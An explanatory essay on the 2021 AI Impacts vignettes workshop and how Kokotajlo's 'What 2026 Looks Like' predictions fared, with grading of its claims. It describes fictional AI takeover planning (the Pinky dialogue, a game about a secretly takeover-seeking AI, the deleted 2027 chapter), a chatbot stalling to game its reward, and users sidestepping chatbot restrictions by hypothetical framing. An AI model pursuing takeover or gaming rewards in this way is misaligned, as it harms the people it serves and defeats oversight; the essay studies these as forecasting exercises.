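# The 2021 AI Impacts Vignettes Workshop and How Its Scenarios Aged

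## The June 2021 workshop and the vignettes written for it

The AI Impacts vignettes workshop was an online event on 25 and 26 June 2021. Participants wrote stories about how AI might develop, read each other's drafts and objected to what they found implausible. The organisers called these stories vignettes, meaning short, concrete, plausible accounts of AI development and its effects that the author expects to revise under criticism. A future history is a vignette told in chronological order, as if the narrator were looking back on events that have not yet happened. The best-known example from the workshop is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), which covers the years 2022 to 2026. Those years are almost over, so readers can compare the story with what happened.

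AI Impacts is a small research group that studies questions about the future of AI that might affect people's decisions. Katja Grace, who co-founded it, is best known for surveys that ask machine-learning researchers when they expect AI to match human abilities. Her co-organiser, Kokotajlo, then worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches the worst outcomes that advanced AI might bring and supported his work on the event. The idea for the workshop came from John Salvatier, who had co-written one of Grace's surveys.

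The best-known language model of the time was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and worked by predicting the next piece of a text. With a few examples in the prompt, it could translate, summarise, answer trivia questions and write passable paragraphs on most subjects. It also made up facts, became incoherent within a few pages and got long multiplications wrong. GitHub announced Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, three days after the workshop ended, and OpenAI released ChatGPT seventeen months later. The participants were extrapolating from a text-completion program that few people outside the field had used.

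### The format and its purposes

Grace and Kokotajlo had tried the format some months earlier at a "Vignettes Day". In *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, Kokotajlo (2021) invited people to the June event, which would run from 10am to about 4pm California time on a Friday and Saturday in the Walled Garden, an online meeting space belonging to the forum LessWrong. People could come on the Friday if this counted as work for them, on the Saturday if it counted as play, or on both days if they were keen. They didn't need literary talent or realistic views about the future, because the point was to write down the views they had and improve them. Anyone who did not want to write could come just to criticise.

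A participant drafted a plausible history of the world that focused on whatever mattered for AI, and others read it and criticized its weak points. Kokotajlo gave two examples of such objections. One was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" The other concerned a story in which twenty nations promise each other not to build AI agents, where the critic asks why they would promise and how the promise would hold. The author then revised the draft, and the others read it again. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), a page published that October, describes the same process, repeated until the objections about realism subside.

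*What 2026 Looks Like* still shows evidence of this. Kokotajlo had written that most of America got its news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. Grace pointed out that many Americans over forty got theirs from television, radio and print, and that many who read news online went directly to news sites. Kokotajlo kept the sentence but added a note conceding that it was probably an exaggeration.

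That does correct real errors, and it takes little effort. But stopping when objections subside is a weaker test than it looks, because critics who share the author's assumptions run out of objections early. The drafting may also do more good than the criticism. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (2024) describes a similar later event, where participants wrote a story in five stages and then revised it in groups of three. Nearly all of the 23 survey respondents thought the event was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. One of the organisers thought the event had mostly got people to do something they had long meant to do.

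AI Impacts gives five purposes for the project. The first is to check that abstract views about the future of AI have plausible concrete instances, especially the view that AI will cause human extinction and the proposals for avoiding it. Someone who holds such a view should be able to write a plausible story in which it comes true. If they can't, that counts against the view, although the writer may just lack imagination. The second purpose is to build better intuitions by thinking scenarios through. The third is to notice themes that recur across stories and may deserve broader thought. The fourth is to illustrate more of the feasible futures, so that people are less biased towards the few they have already pictured. The fifth is to keep a collection that others can use.

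According to the same page, authors drafted their vignettes with "no particular systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios". This is a problem for the third and fourth purposes. If propaganda turns up in several vignettes, that may be because it is a likely effect of AI, or because the people who came to an online event on LessWrong in 2021 were worried about it, and there is no way to tell which from the vignettes. The lack of a systematic method does not affect the first purpose, because a single plausible story is enough to show that a view has a concrete instance.

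AI Impacts still counted only two workshops when Grace edited the project page in November 2022. The group included some of the project's vignettes in a larger list, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), alongside mainstream entertainment and other stories written to understand the future of AI. Readers can filter the list by theme, by type of scenario (such as a government project or a sudden jump in ability) and by how strongly AI Impacts recommends a piece, a rating the group calls very rough and probably inconsistent. The project page doesn't give the total number of vignettes.

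### Scenarios and probability forecasts

A probability forecast gives the chance that a claim will turn out to be true, such as a 70 per cent chance that a company will release a certain kind of product by a certain date. Anyone can score a forecaster who makes many of these, since claims given a 70 per cent chance should come true about seven times in ten. A scenario usually has no such numbers, and its author instead commits to a sequence of particular events, each leading to the next.

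Detail makes a story more useful but less likely to be true. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 claims. If a story made that many independent claims, each with an 80 per cent chance of coming true, its author should expect 28 of them to do so. The chance of all 35 coming true would be 0.8³⁵, or about one in 2,500. For the whole story to have an even chance, each claim would have to be about 98 per cent likely.

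Real claims depend on one another. If a boom in chatbots fails to arrive in one year, the products that depend on it will not arrive in the next. In the extreme case, either all 35 claims are right or all are wrong. The expected number of hits is still 28, but the author has an 80% chance of getting all 35 right and a 20% chance of getting none right. Such dependence makes the complete story more likely to come true and makes the number of hits a noisier measure of the author's skill.

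Any detailed scenario, even a good one, will probably not happen exactly as written, so this is a weak objection to one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised it in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* against a later scenario by Kokotajlo and others, which he gave a very small probability of coming true exactly. Kokotajlo had said of his 2021 story that he fully expected the world to diverge from it quickly, and he challenged anyone who held that against him to produce a vignette of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair challenge to a critic, but it doesn't help a reader decide how much weight to give the story. Marcus's better complaint was that the later scenario came with no alternatives and no estimate of how likely they were. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* (2025) makes the related point that specific disasters and specific happy endings are both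 easy to refute, and that the harder question is what share of all possible paths ends well.

A scenario can expose a missing step, which a list of probabilities mostly can't. Kokotajlo observed that most authors write backwards, arranging events to reach an ending they already know. An author who writes forwards has to ask at each point what people would really do next, and sometimes finds no good answer. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo went on to lead, turns this into a test for policy proposals. The proposer tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and discovers the difficulties in the attempt.

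### "The Language of Bird"

Some participants used the workshop to explore futures they did not expect. *The Language of Bird* (2021) appeared on LessWrong on the evening of the second day. Its author, John Wentworth, studies alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He said at the top that he did not think this future was likely. He would expect this sort of future if his research went far better than he thought it would, the world adopted it rapidly, and most other machine-learning research stalled in the meantime.

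The vignette is written as a short talk at PyCon 2028, a Python programming conference. In the story, researchers have discovered that although the brain's low-level wiring is as messy as everyone thought, concepts such as "bookshelf" are stored as sensible mathematical objects. Bird is a programming language built on those objects. A programmer who imports Bird's Bookshelf gets an accurate translation of her own concept of a bookshelf, including all its links to shelves, books, the places where bookshelves stand, and ultimately sensors and motors.

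This matters for alignment because a machine-learning system optimises the objective its designers wrote down, which may differ from the one they meant. A system that finds a difference will exploit it, a failure called Goodharting. In Bird, an engineer can give a learning algorithm the objective "put a strawberry on a plate" and get a strawberry on a plate.

An objective written in Bird means only what it states. A person who asks for a strawberry also means that nobody should die in the process, but the Bird version doesn't include this unless someone adds it. The omission is harmless in contracts between humans, because law and custom already supply the rest, so Bird's main use in the story is in smart contracts, which are agreements written as code that carries itself out. For AI systems, where the omission can do harm, the speaker's obvious remedy is to write "do what I mean" in Bird.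 But that involves agency and self-reference, and the researchers of 2028 have not yet worked out the data structures for those.

The comments focused on this gap. One reader liked the idea of finding the concept "I am being helpful" inside a system's model of the world and marking it as the goal, but listed ways it could fail. The engineers might mark the wrong concept. What looks like one goal might break into parts that work against each other, as "name a three-digit prime number" breaks into naming one number, making it three digits long and making it prime. One answer was to give every part a veto. The system might also adopt dangerous subgoals on the way. And a system that does original research will form new concepts, which could shift the meaning of the old ones. The same reader also saw a first-person problem. A computer could learn what "Alice is following human norms" means by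 watching people, but the designers need it to grasp "I am following human norms". Training it on human labels would instead teach it "I am following human norms as far as the humans can tell".

The thread produced a small construction for the self-reference. Let the environment be a list X, and let its first entry, X0, be the system's own model M. The model has to match the environment, so M must begin with a copy of M, which must begin with a copy of M, and so on without end. A pointer could stop the regress, but a pointer inside M may refer only to an entry of M, never to M as a whole. The way out is to write one copy in full and let its first entry point back to that copy:

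M = [[pointer(0), X1, …, Xn−1], X1, …, Xn−1]

This gives a finite model of a world that contains the model. It doesn't attach a goal to the right spot in it, and nobody in the thread claimed to know how to do that reliably.

The vignette failed as a forecast because its stated condition, that machine learning would stall, did not hold. The strawberry problem has also changed. In 2026 people instruct language models in ordinary English, and the models usually fill in the unspoken context because the text they learned from is full of it. Bird lacked that ability. But people still don't have what Bird supplied, a specification that an engineer can inspect and rely on to mean the same thing every time. Even this difference is smaller than it looks. One commenter suggested that Bird's concepts would have to be matters of degree, so that a contract might depend on whether Bird, shown certain documents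 and camera footage, assigned a probability above 99 per cent to the statement that a party had tried in good faith. Wentworth agreed that this was basically what he meant, and a "formal" concept of that kind is fairly similar to a trained neural network.

### Slower takeovers, lost science and two games

Wentworth also wrote a vignette that rests on nearly the opposite assumption. He posted *Potential Bottlenecks to Taking Over The World* (2021) on 6 July and labelled it another snippet from the vignettes event. It is a dialogue between an AI called Pinky and its owner Brian, who wants to take over the world. Pinky reports that this will take at least 15 years. The story assumes that intelligence is not the limiting factor. Experiments and building things still take time, the stock market is still reasonably efficient, and coordination is still hard.

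Pinky's plan starts with replacing cognitive work: call centres, most of the media, all advertising and the whole software industry. That brings in a few trillion dollars. Dominating the media takes five years, and gaining de facto control over most government policy takes another five. The first serious obstacle is that human managers would game any incentives Pinky could design. Copies of Pinky would do little better, because each copy's picture of the world drifts as it learns. Pinky could freeze that picture, which would cripple learning, or keep all the copies synchronised, which would require transferring enormous amounts of data. Physical projects would also be slow. Pinky expects to speed up fusion research by a factor of 100 at most, largely by cutting out the funding process, and to need at least two years to find a viable design. For at least ten years, it would be cheaper to have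 humans build things than to kill them and use robots.

Several readers disputed the point about copies. Wentworth replied that he did not expect it to be a major barrier either, and that the story was exploring the case in which it was. The barrier would be real if human concepts made sense only inside a human picture of the world, whereas Bird depends on concepts that translate cleanly. Developers in 2026 run many copies of one model on a single project, but those copies generally share fixed parameters, which is the first of Pinky's two options. Their success is therefore little evidence about copies that go on learning separately. The story's early predictions have held up well. Software, writing and customer service were among the first kinds of work that language models took on, and robots have progressed more slowly. The 15-year figure remains untested.

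Donald Hobson contributed a much bleaker story, three paragraphs long, as a comment under the announcement. In it, AI systems become good at producing virulent memes and convincing ideologies on demand. A few people notice and filter what they read, but most of society starts deciding things on political grounds, ideologues crowd real researchers out of the universities, and small civil wars break out between neighbours. Chip-making gets worse because nobody is left who can think clearly about hard technical problems. The people who built the ideology generator never shared it widely, so that technology disappears too. Societies slowly develop immunity, so their beliefs remain crazy but no longer do much damage, and many years of stagnation pass before the culture is ready for science again.

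The mechanism is interesting because AI destroys the conditions for its own progress. Hobson gave no dates, which makes the story hard to refute, but nothing like the middle of it had begun by December 2026. Chips kept improving and AI research sped up. The vignette also didn't go through the second half of the workshop's method, at least in public, as none of the other comments under the announcement discusses it. Commenters could have asked, for example, why chip companies with billions at stake would not protect their own engineers.

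*Two AI-risk-related game design ideas* (2021) is more loosely connected to the workshop. Kokotajlo posted it on 5 August, the day before *What 2026 Looks Like*, and it links to the announcement, but he did not present it as a vignette. The first idea is a role-playing game like Dungeons and Dragons, in which the players jointly control an AI that secretly wants to take over the world and the game master runs everyone else. The rules give ordinary players some of an AI's advantages. They may stop the clock and confer for as long as they like, to simulate the AI's speed of thought. They may also undo a bad move, since a better mind would have foreseen the result. When copies of the AI cannot communicate, the game master sends some of the players to another room.

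The second idea is a version of the strategy game StarCraft in which a player can build a supercomputer that summons a stronger player from the internet. The newcomer may be on the summoner's side or may win only if everybody else loses, and only the newcomer knows which. Research centres make a loyal newcomer more likely, but they use resources that a rival might be putting into tanks, so players are tempted to skip them and keep the newcomer under guard instead.

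*The Treacherous Turn is finished* (2023) announced in May 2023 that the role-playing game was complete. A team had developed it from a project that Kokotajlo mentored at AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to the field. In its starter scenario, the players take the role of a game-playing AI whose score depends on expressions of human happiness. In the announcement, Kokotajlo again recommended scenario-writing, calling it a "massively underrated forecasting and planning exercise", and said that source material for takeover stories was getting easier to find every month.

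## "What 2026 Looks Like" as written in August 2021

Kokotajlo wrote the first half of his story at the workshop and the harder second half afterwards. Workshop participants, colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk and several others influenced the draft, which appeared on LessWrong as *What 2026 looks like* on 6 August 2021.

### Aims and method

Kokotajlo thought that serious conversation about the future of AI was mostly too abstract. People argued about how much economic growth might accelerate, or whether one AI project or several would end up in control, without describing the world they had in mind. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had written a set of "tales of doom" that came closest to what Kokotajlo wanted. Readers had found the tales helpful, but they lacked dates, durations and numbers. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, had asked for a story that included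 world GDP for every year until AI began improving itself explosively. Shlegeris couldn't write a plausible one unless everything happened ridiculously fast. Kokotajlo's story has the dates and many of the numbers, but its only detail about GDP is that AI has no visible effect on growth through 2026.

Kokotajlo wrote the scenario year by year. He described the most plausible 2022 he could, then treated it as having happened when he wrote 2023. At several points he kept something that seemed implausible because he could not think of anything better.

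Writing the most likely next year each time keeps a story coherent, but it doesn't necessarily produce the most likely future. Suppose 2023 has a 40% chance of a boom, a 30% chance of mild disappointment and a 30% chance of a crash. The author writes the boom and builds every later year on it, although a year without a boom was more likely. One reader also suspected that the length of the steps affects the pace. An author who writes in two-year steps might put about as much change into each step as another puts into one year, so the same story would take twice as long. The reader doubted that the effect was that large but would have been surprised to find none. Trends in computing constrain the timing of some of Kokotajlo's numbers, but nothing similar constrains the speed of his social changes.

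The post originally had a second title, "Daniel's median future", so Shah (2021), in *Building AIs that learn and think like people*, summarised it as Kokotajlo's median expectations. "Median" suits a single quantity, such as the size of the largest model, better than a story, because nobody can rank whole futures and pick the middle one. Kokotajlo had added the second title because he hoped other people would write their own versions of 2026, and he didn't want to keep the better title to himself. He removed it when no other versions appeared.

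Kokotajlo challenged critics to show a better vignette of their own, but few people could do so because it required them to have written something in 2021. One commenter, though, spent half an hour on a year-by-year list of predictions, in which language models would use browsers in 2022 and pass the bar exam in 2023. Kokotajlo replied that this was exactly what he had hoped to inspire, though he expected models to grow more slowly than the commenter did.

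### From chatbots to a plateau, 2022 to 2024

Kokotajlo explained his technical reasoning to Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He started with models that predict text and asked at each stage what developers would obviously do next. First they would train the models to produce useful text, turning them into chatbots. Next they would train the chatbots to write notes to themselves and search the web while working out an answer. Then they would connect several models, so that one could call another and a third could check the work. He thought he had been lucky with the exact years.

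In the story's 2022, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have models about the size of GPT-3 that learn from images and video as well as text. The companies fine-tune them, which means training them further for a particular purpose such as conversation. The resulting chatbots are erratic, and intellectuals consider them shallow, but people enjoy them enough to pay. The day after posting, Kokotajlo learned that chatbots already had ten million active users in China. He added an estimate that the world market was worth about $2 billion a year and growing 30% annually, and predicted that it would grow faster.

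The first "bureaucracies" also appear in 2022. This was Kokotajlo's word for programs that chain many calls to a language model into one larger system. If a user said "Buy me a USB stick", one bureaucracy would interpret the request and pass it to a smaller one, the "smart buyer", which would search the web, compare prices and reviews, and place the order. In the scenario, such programs are still mostly an aspiration in 2022.

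In the scenario's 2023, the largest models have about half a trillion parameters, roughly three times as many as GPT-3. Each takes a year and hundreds of millions of dollars to train, uses a significant share of the chips that Nvidia and other companies make, and earns back its cost within a year or so. Investors put a lot of money into applications, most of which don't work yet, and commentators argue bitterly over whether the models have common sense. Almost half of the people who work on AI risk now expect some point of no return by 2030. Self-driving cars and delivery drones remain a disappointment.

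The high cost of the 2023 models leads to a pause in 2024. Companies refine the models they have, and the largest training run stays at about 5×10²⁵ FLOP (total arithmetic operations). Enthusiasm fades because the promised assistants have not arrived and because the public starts to associate chatbots with a lonely man in a basement who thinks his only friend, a chatbot, is conscious. New factories ease the chip shortage, even though the United States and China are fighting over chips with export controls and tariffs.

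A single pass through the network is like a snap judgement, so the assistants have to rely on notes to themselves for longer tasks. They fail because these notes tend to turn into gibberish. The models don't cleverly deceive anyone. A chatbot rewarded for long conversations stalls to keep the user talking, and the company notices and changes the reward.

Propaganda is the exception to the lull. Russia and others use language models to produce more of it at lower cost. Publishers already test rival headlines on readers, and now they have models write and test whole opening paragraphs. Political campaigns train models on polling data, rewarding content that moves people towards a chosen opinion. News feeds learn to steer users away from saying anything in the next 48 hours that the platform would want to censor. Kokotajlo presents all this as an extension of existing practice, but moving from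 rewarding clicks to rewarding changes of mind is an important step. It requires a way to measure persuasion, which he assumes pollsters and platforms have.

### Diplomacy and cheaper training, 2025

In the story, AI systems reach the level of human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and may break their promises. Kokotajlo expected useful agents to come from combining language models with the kind of game-playing systems built in the 2010s. Language models had broad knowledge but pursued goals poorly, and the game-playing systems, which pursued goals well, knew nothing outside their games. Developers in the story put a language model inside a larger system and train the whole by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful play. Kokotajlo told Collier that he picked Diplomacy because a language model could plausibly play it. A million people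 join an online version, giving the AI opponents other than copies of itself.

By this point in the scenario, developers care less about making models bigger than about running them for longer, in well-designed bureaucracies, before they answer. Safety researchers ask models whether they are aligned and set traps in which treachery appears to benefit the model. Some models press a "kill all humans" button. This attracts press coverage but persuades few people, because models in other set-ups refuse to press it or argue that Islam is true. Kokotajlo described the Islam example to Collier as his control group. If researchers can coax a model into saying almost anything, an alarming answer is weak evidence of what it would do in other situations.

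The story also puts a number on the falling cost of training. The cost of a run is the number of operations it needs multiplied by the price of each operation. Better algorithms and better-chosen data cut the first by a factor of ten between 2020 and 2025, and cheaper, more specialised hardware cuts the second by another factor of ten:

$1 billion × 1/10 × 1/10 = $10 million

A hundredfold fall in five years means that the cost halves about every nine months. Kokotajlo took the approach from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated when transformative AI would become affordable. Her model combines hardware prices, algorithmic progress and how much developers are willing to spend. He expected the first two to improve about 50% faster in the near term than she did, and spending to be somewhat lower. If "50% faster" refers to the exponential rate, her figures imply only about a twentyfold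 fall over the same period.

In the story, falling costs let progress continue while budgets stay flat. A company that spends $300 million in 2025 gets what would have cost $30 billion in 2020. Falling costs may also explain an odd jump in model size. The largest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023, and nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, yet in 2025 models are "trillions of parameters big already". The jump would be affordable, but it would have to happen within about a year, just as developers were losing interest in size.

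### Assistants, territories and class consciousness, 2026

The method that worked for Diplomacy produces AI assistants that finally do serious economic work. Others play video games with users and chat about the game. Startups multiply, the stock market goes wild and chips become scarce again. Some workers lose their jobs to automation, but this looks no different from earlier waves of technology.

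The propaganda of 2024 has meanwhile divided the internet into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Most people stay in one and adopt its opinions without noticing. Kokotajlo attributes the small number of territories to the cost of building models that censor and persuade. A small company rents Google's models and accepts the opinions that come with them. A group that wants something else has to build everything itself, as Mormons do in the story when they create a "Christian Coalition" with its own email, social network and payment system. The coalition's software has many bugs, and its propaganda is years out of date.

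In Kokotajlo's scenario, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots and ask them about their feelings millions of times a day. This leads to chatbot class consciousness, in which chatbots settle on a shared story about their feelings, wishes and place in society. Training pushes them to learn about themselves, because chatbots that know nothing about how they work give disappointing answers. It also pushes them to give a consistent account, because contradictions embarrass their makers. Flatly denying any feelings would be consistent too, but it bores people. The chatbots of the Western left therefore end up describing their pains and pleasures, calling the present system unjust and wishing for a luxurious utopia shared with humans. Excerpts go viral, and more users ask for the same.

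Some companies try to stop this, but users get round them by asking what the chatbot would feel if it had feelings. The companies settle for a warning that the subject is speculative, with links to further reading. Nobody in the story can show whether the chatbots are sincere, deceiving people or feeling nothing. The argument assumes that competition for users outweighs the companies' wish to avoid trouble, and Kokotajlo gives little evidence for that. Still, the passage is a good example of what he wanted from the exercise. He told Collier that he thought to ask the question only when he reached that point in the story.

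### Objections in 2021

Commenters questioned the slow growth of the models. One, avturchin, pointed out that tripling or quadrupling the parameter count in three years would be a sharp slowdown, and mentioned a rumour that GPT-4 would have 32 trillion parameters. Kokotajlo confirmed that he expected a slowdown for dense networks, which use all their parameters on every input. He said a dense model with 32 trillion parameters by 2023 would surprise him and make him expect advanced AI sooner, unless it performed worse than past trends implied.

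SoerenMind asked why a model only three times the size of GPT-3 would be much better, when GPT-3 had been more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. Better data, fine-tuning and images help explain the improvement in the story, but its compute figure is a stronger answer. GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train, and the largest run in the story uses roughly 160 times as much. With three times the parameters, that is enough compute for more than fifty times as much training data, so Kokotajlo expected training to scale up far more than the number of parameters.

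The commenter steven0461 thought that culture changes more slowly than this, and could more easily imagine the stereotype of the chatbot user mattering after ten years than after one. He thought the same of the divided internet. Kokotajlo replied that a stereotype can form quickly, and that this one only had to reduce the enthusiasm a little. He agreed that predicting a complete right-wing alternative internet within a few years was probably too bold, though he noted that China already had its own and that American conservatives were beginning to build separate media and social networks. He defended his pessimism about AI tools that detect propaganda, arguing that propaganda often relies on selective emphasis, so a filter that looks for falsehoods would miss much of it, and that each faction would train its own filter against the others.

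Zach Stein-Perlman objected that with AI so important and so much in the public eye, any functional government would be regulating it, or at least influencing its development through the threat of regulation. The story does include chip controls and a patchwork of badly enforced rules on propaganda. It explains the lack of further regulation by saying that Western politicians are products of the same poisoned media and can agree on very little. That is a reasonable explanation for their failure to regulate political speech, but it is less convincing for ordinary assistants and chatbots, which the parties would have less reason to fight about.

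### The missing 2027

Kokotajlo published the first five years of the story to get feedback, and said in the post that he would keep writing until it reached a "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." He never published the rest. In a December 2022 review of *What 2026 looks like*, he said that his unfinished draft for 2027 contained an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. Runaway progress would also begin that year and probably lead to a singularity in 2028 or 2029, with technology far beyond anything humans could have built. When he wrote the story, his median date for advanced AI was about 2029.

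He had stopped because he found a takeover difficult and confusing to write about. In April 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel more bluntly, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that he had "chickened out". AI was starting to automate its own development in the draft, and the uncertainty had become too great, so he deleted the last chapter.

Much of the discussion under the review concerned a detail of the ending, in which machines dismantle Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. Kokotajlo thought factories able to double their number every month might do this in half a year. A critic replied that the energy needed would melt the equipment, and Kokotajlo accepted that heat was a real problem. But building the swarm more slowly would not prevent the takeover, which comes earlier and needs no such engineering.

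He described the draft mainly because readers who expected advanced AI to be more than twenty years away had found the published years about right. He thought they had missed where the story was heading. He asked them to name any ability that AI would need to speed up AI research, or to take over, that the systems of 2026 did not already have in at least a weak and rapidly improving form. One candidate is original research. In the story's 2025, models produce almost no useful new ideas about alignment, and the single good one is probably luck. Someone with long timelines could reasonably have read that as a sign that AI would not be doing original research two years later.

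## How the predictions for 2022 to 2024 held up

When Kokotajlo reviewed *What 2026 looks like* in December 2022, he thought its chatbots were "basically on trend". A month earlier he had felt mildly bad about giving them such a central role, but the public's response to ChatGPT reassured him. In the story, the models of 2022 "make GPT-3 look like GPT-1". One reader thought the story had gone slightly too far, since GPT-3 did not seem obsolete yet. Kokotajlo replied that there was almost no reason to use the original version anymore, and that people often credited it with the work of its successor, GPT-3.5. But he admitted he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were.

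Both of them had a defensible position, because the story doesn't define "obsolete". Much of the story is similarly vague, and in 2021 Kokotajlo himself called it too imprecise to score.

### Spicer's grading

Jonny Spicer scored the predictions in "What 2026 Looks Like" in February 2025, in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. He went through the entries for 2022, 2023 and 2024 and noted anything he could reasonably state as a meaningful prediction. Some of these included numbers, but others did not, such as "The hype is building", which he restated as the claim that hype was building in 2022.

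Spicer counted 35 claims, but another grader would probably have counted a different number, because one sentence can contain several claims. A single sentence about the models of 2023, for example, covers their size, cost, training time and share of the world's chips. When Spicer asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to extract the predictions, it merged several of these into one, which he counted as an error. It also found two predictions he had missed, including one that the chatbot market would grow by more than 30% a year.

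Spicer took his two scales from a report on futurists' predictions by the research group Arb. A claim scores 2 for correctness if it is unambiguously right, 1 if it is ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it is unambiguously wrong. Difficulty runs from 1 to 5:

- 1: people already generally knew it
- 2: it was the expert consensus
- 3: it was speculative but followed a trend
- 4: it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed
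- 5: it was prescient, with no trend to go on

Multiplying the two scores gives what Arb called "smartness", which can be anything from 0 to 10.

The grading took about an hour, or less than two minutes per claim. Spicer relied mostly on intuition and did a quick web search when he was particularly unsure. He changed several correctness scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a forecaster who worked with Kokotajlo on the later scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland did not check every claim carefully or endorse every score.

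| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Claims | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The yearly counts are Spicer's, but his printed totals are 19, 8 and 6, which add up to only 33. The correct totals give a lower average than the 1.43 he reported:

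(2 × 19 + 1 × 9 + 0 × 7) / 35 = 47/35 ≈ 1.34

An average of 1.43 would need 50 points instead of 47. Spicer may have calculated it from a different version of his scores. The mistake is small and doesn't change his main finding that just over half the claims were completely right. Accuracy fell each year, as expected when each year of a story builds on the one before.

The average smartness score was 3.37. Dividing this by the average correctness gives the average difficulty of the claims that earned credit, with fully right claims counted twice as heavily as partly right ones. That difficulty is about 2.4 using Spicer's average correctness and 2.5 using the corrected one, which is between expert consensus and speculation that follows a trend. Every claim he marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. Kokotajlo therefore did best on claims that, in Spicer's judgement, many experts would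 have accepted in 2021.

Spicer compared these scores with Arb's for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness. He called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average. Kokotajlo was predicting at most three and a half years ahead. Different people also chose and graded the two sets of claims. Dividing smartness by correctness gives Asimov's successes a typical difficulty of about 3.0, so they were harder than Kokotajlo's. The comparison mostly confirms that the near future is easier to predict.

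Spicer had the impression that the technical claims did better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had underestimated what AI would be able to do. For example, the prediction that the models' notes to themselves would contain gibberish was reasonable for only the first eight months of 2024. In September, OpenAI released o1-preview, which according to *AI in 2025* was the first result of extensive training to improve this kind of reasoning.

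### Checking four of the claims

**Training compute.** In the story, the largest training run by 2024 uses about 5×10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computing used to train AI models, gives the same figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. Its highest estimate for a model released in 2024 is 3.8×10²⁵, for both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, so Kokotajlo was also right that 2024 would bring nothing substantially bigger. The exact match with Gemini is partly luck, since Epoch classes that estimate as low-precision. But in October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed no model that the group believed to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, so the story's number was probably within a factor of two.

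This result depends on dating models by their release. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP, about nine times the figure in Kokotajlo's story. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) points out that models are released some time after they are trained, and part of Grok-3's training almost certainly took place in 2024. The pause Kokotajlo predicted did happen, but it was short. Starting from GPT-3, his figure implies that the largest training run grew about 3.6 times a year, whereas Epoch AI puts the trend since 2020 at roughly five times a year.

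Companies also used their computing differently than in the story, where they refine existing models rather than train new ones. During 2024 they announced about two new models a month trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. They did put a lot of computing into experiments to find better training recipes, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes, which is closer to the story's "playing around with their models". Kokotajlo predicted year-long training runs in 2023, which was much too early. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that the longest runs will last a year by around 2029.

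**Revenue.** Spicer was particularly impressed by the prediction that 2023 revenue would pay back training costs within about a year. The prediction was very probably right. Epoch AI puts the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run at tens of millions of dollars, and a few of the largest runs may have cost a few hundred million. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reports that leading models were soon earning billions after the launch of ChatGPT, though it gives no figure for 2023 alone. The prediction didn't require companies to be profitable, however, since revenue also has to cover staff, failed experiments and the cost of answering users.

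The story's entry for 2024 describes the United States and China as in a "full-on chip battle now, with export controls and tariffs", which was true that year. Some readers treat this as a miss because the United States had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but the entry doesn't say when the controls began. A grader could reasonably give this claim 1 or 2.

**Hype and chip supply.** Spicer thought two other claims about 2024 were the furthest off. One was that hype would begin to fade because chatbots had already captured most of their users. A commenter replied that this seemed "completely on the money". They may have been thinking of different things, since many people were disappointed with AI products that year. But the story's reason was wrong. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 300 million in December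 2024. Investors did not lose interest either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

The other claim was that the chip shortage would ease because the industry had built "lots of new fabs" (chip factories). Spicer found seven that had opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. This undermines the claim about new fabs more clearly than the prediction that the shortage would ease, because existing factories can also increase supply.

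### "He got it all right"

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the most generous verdict. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published in April 2025, he wrote of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right", then immediately listed three exceptions: the date of the export controls, the date at which AI mastered Diplomacy, and the wave of AI propaganda, which he thought had not materialised. He suggested that someone who didn't know the publication date could take Kokotajlo's post for a slightly garbled history of the previous four years. He also said that Kokotajlo wrote it two years before ChatGPT existed, but the gap was about sixteen months.

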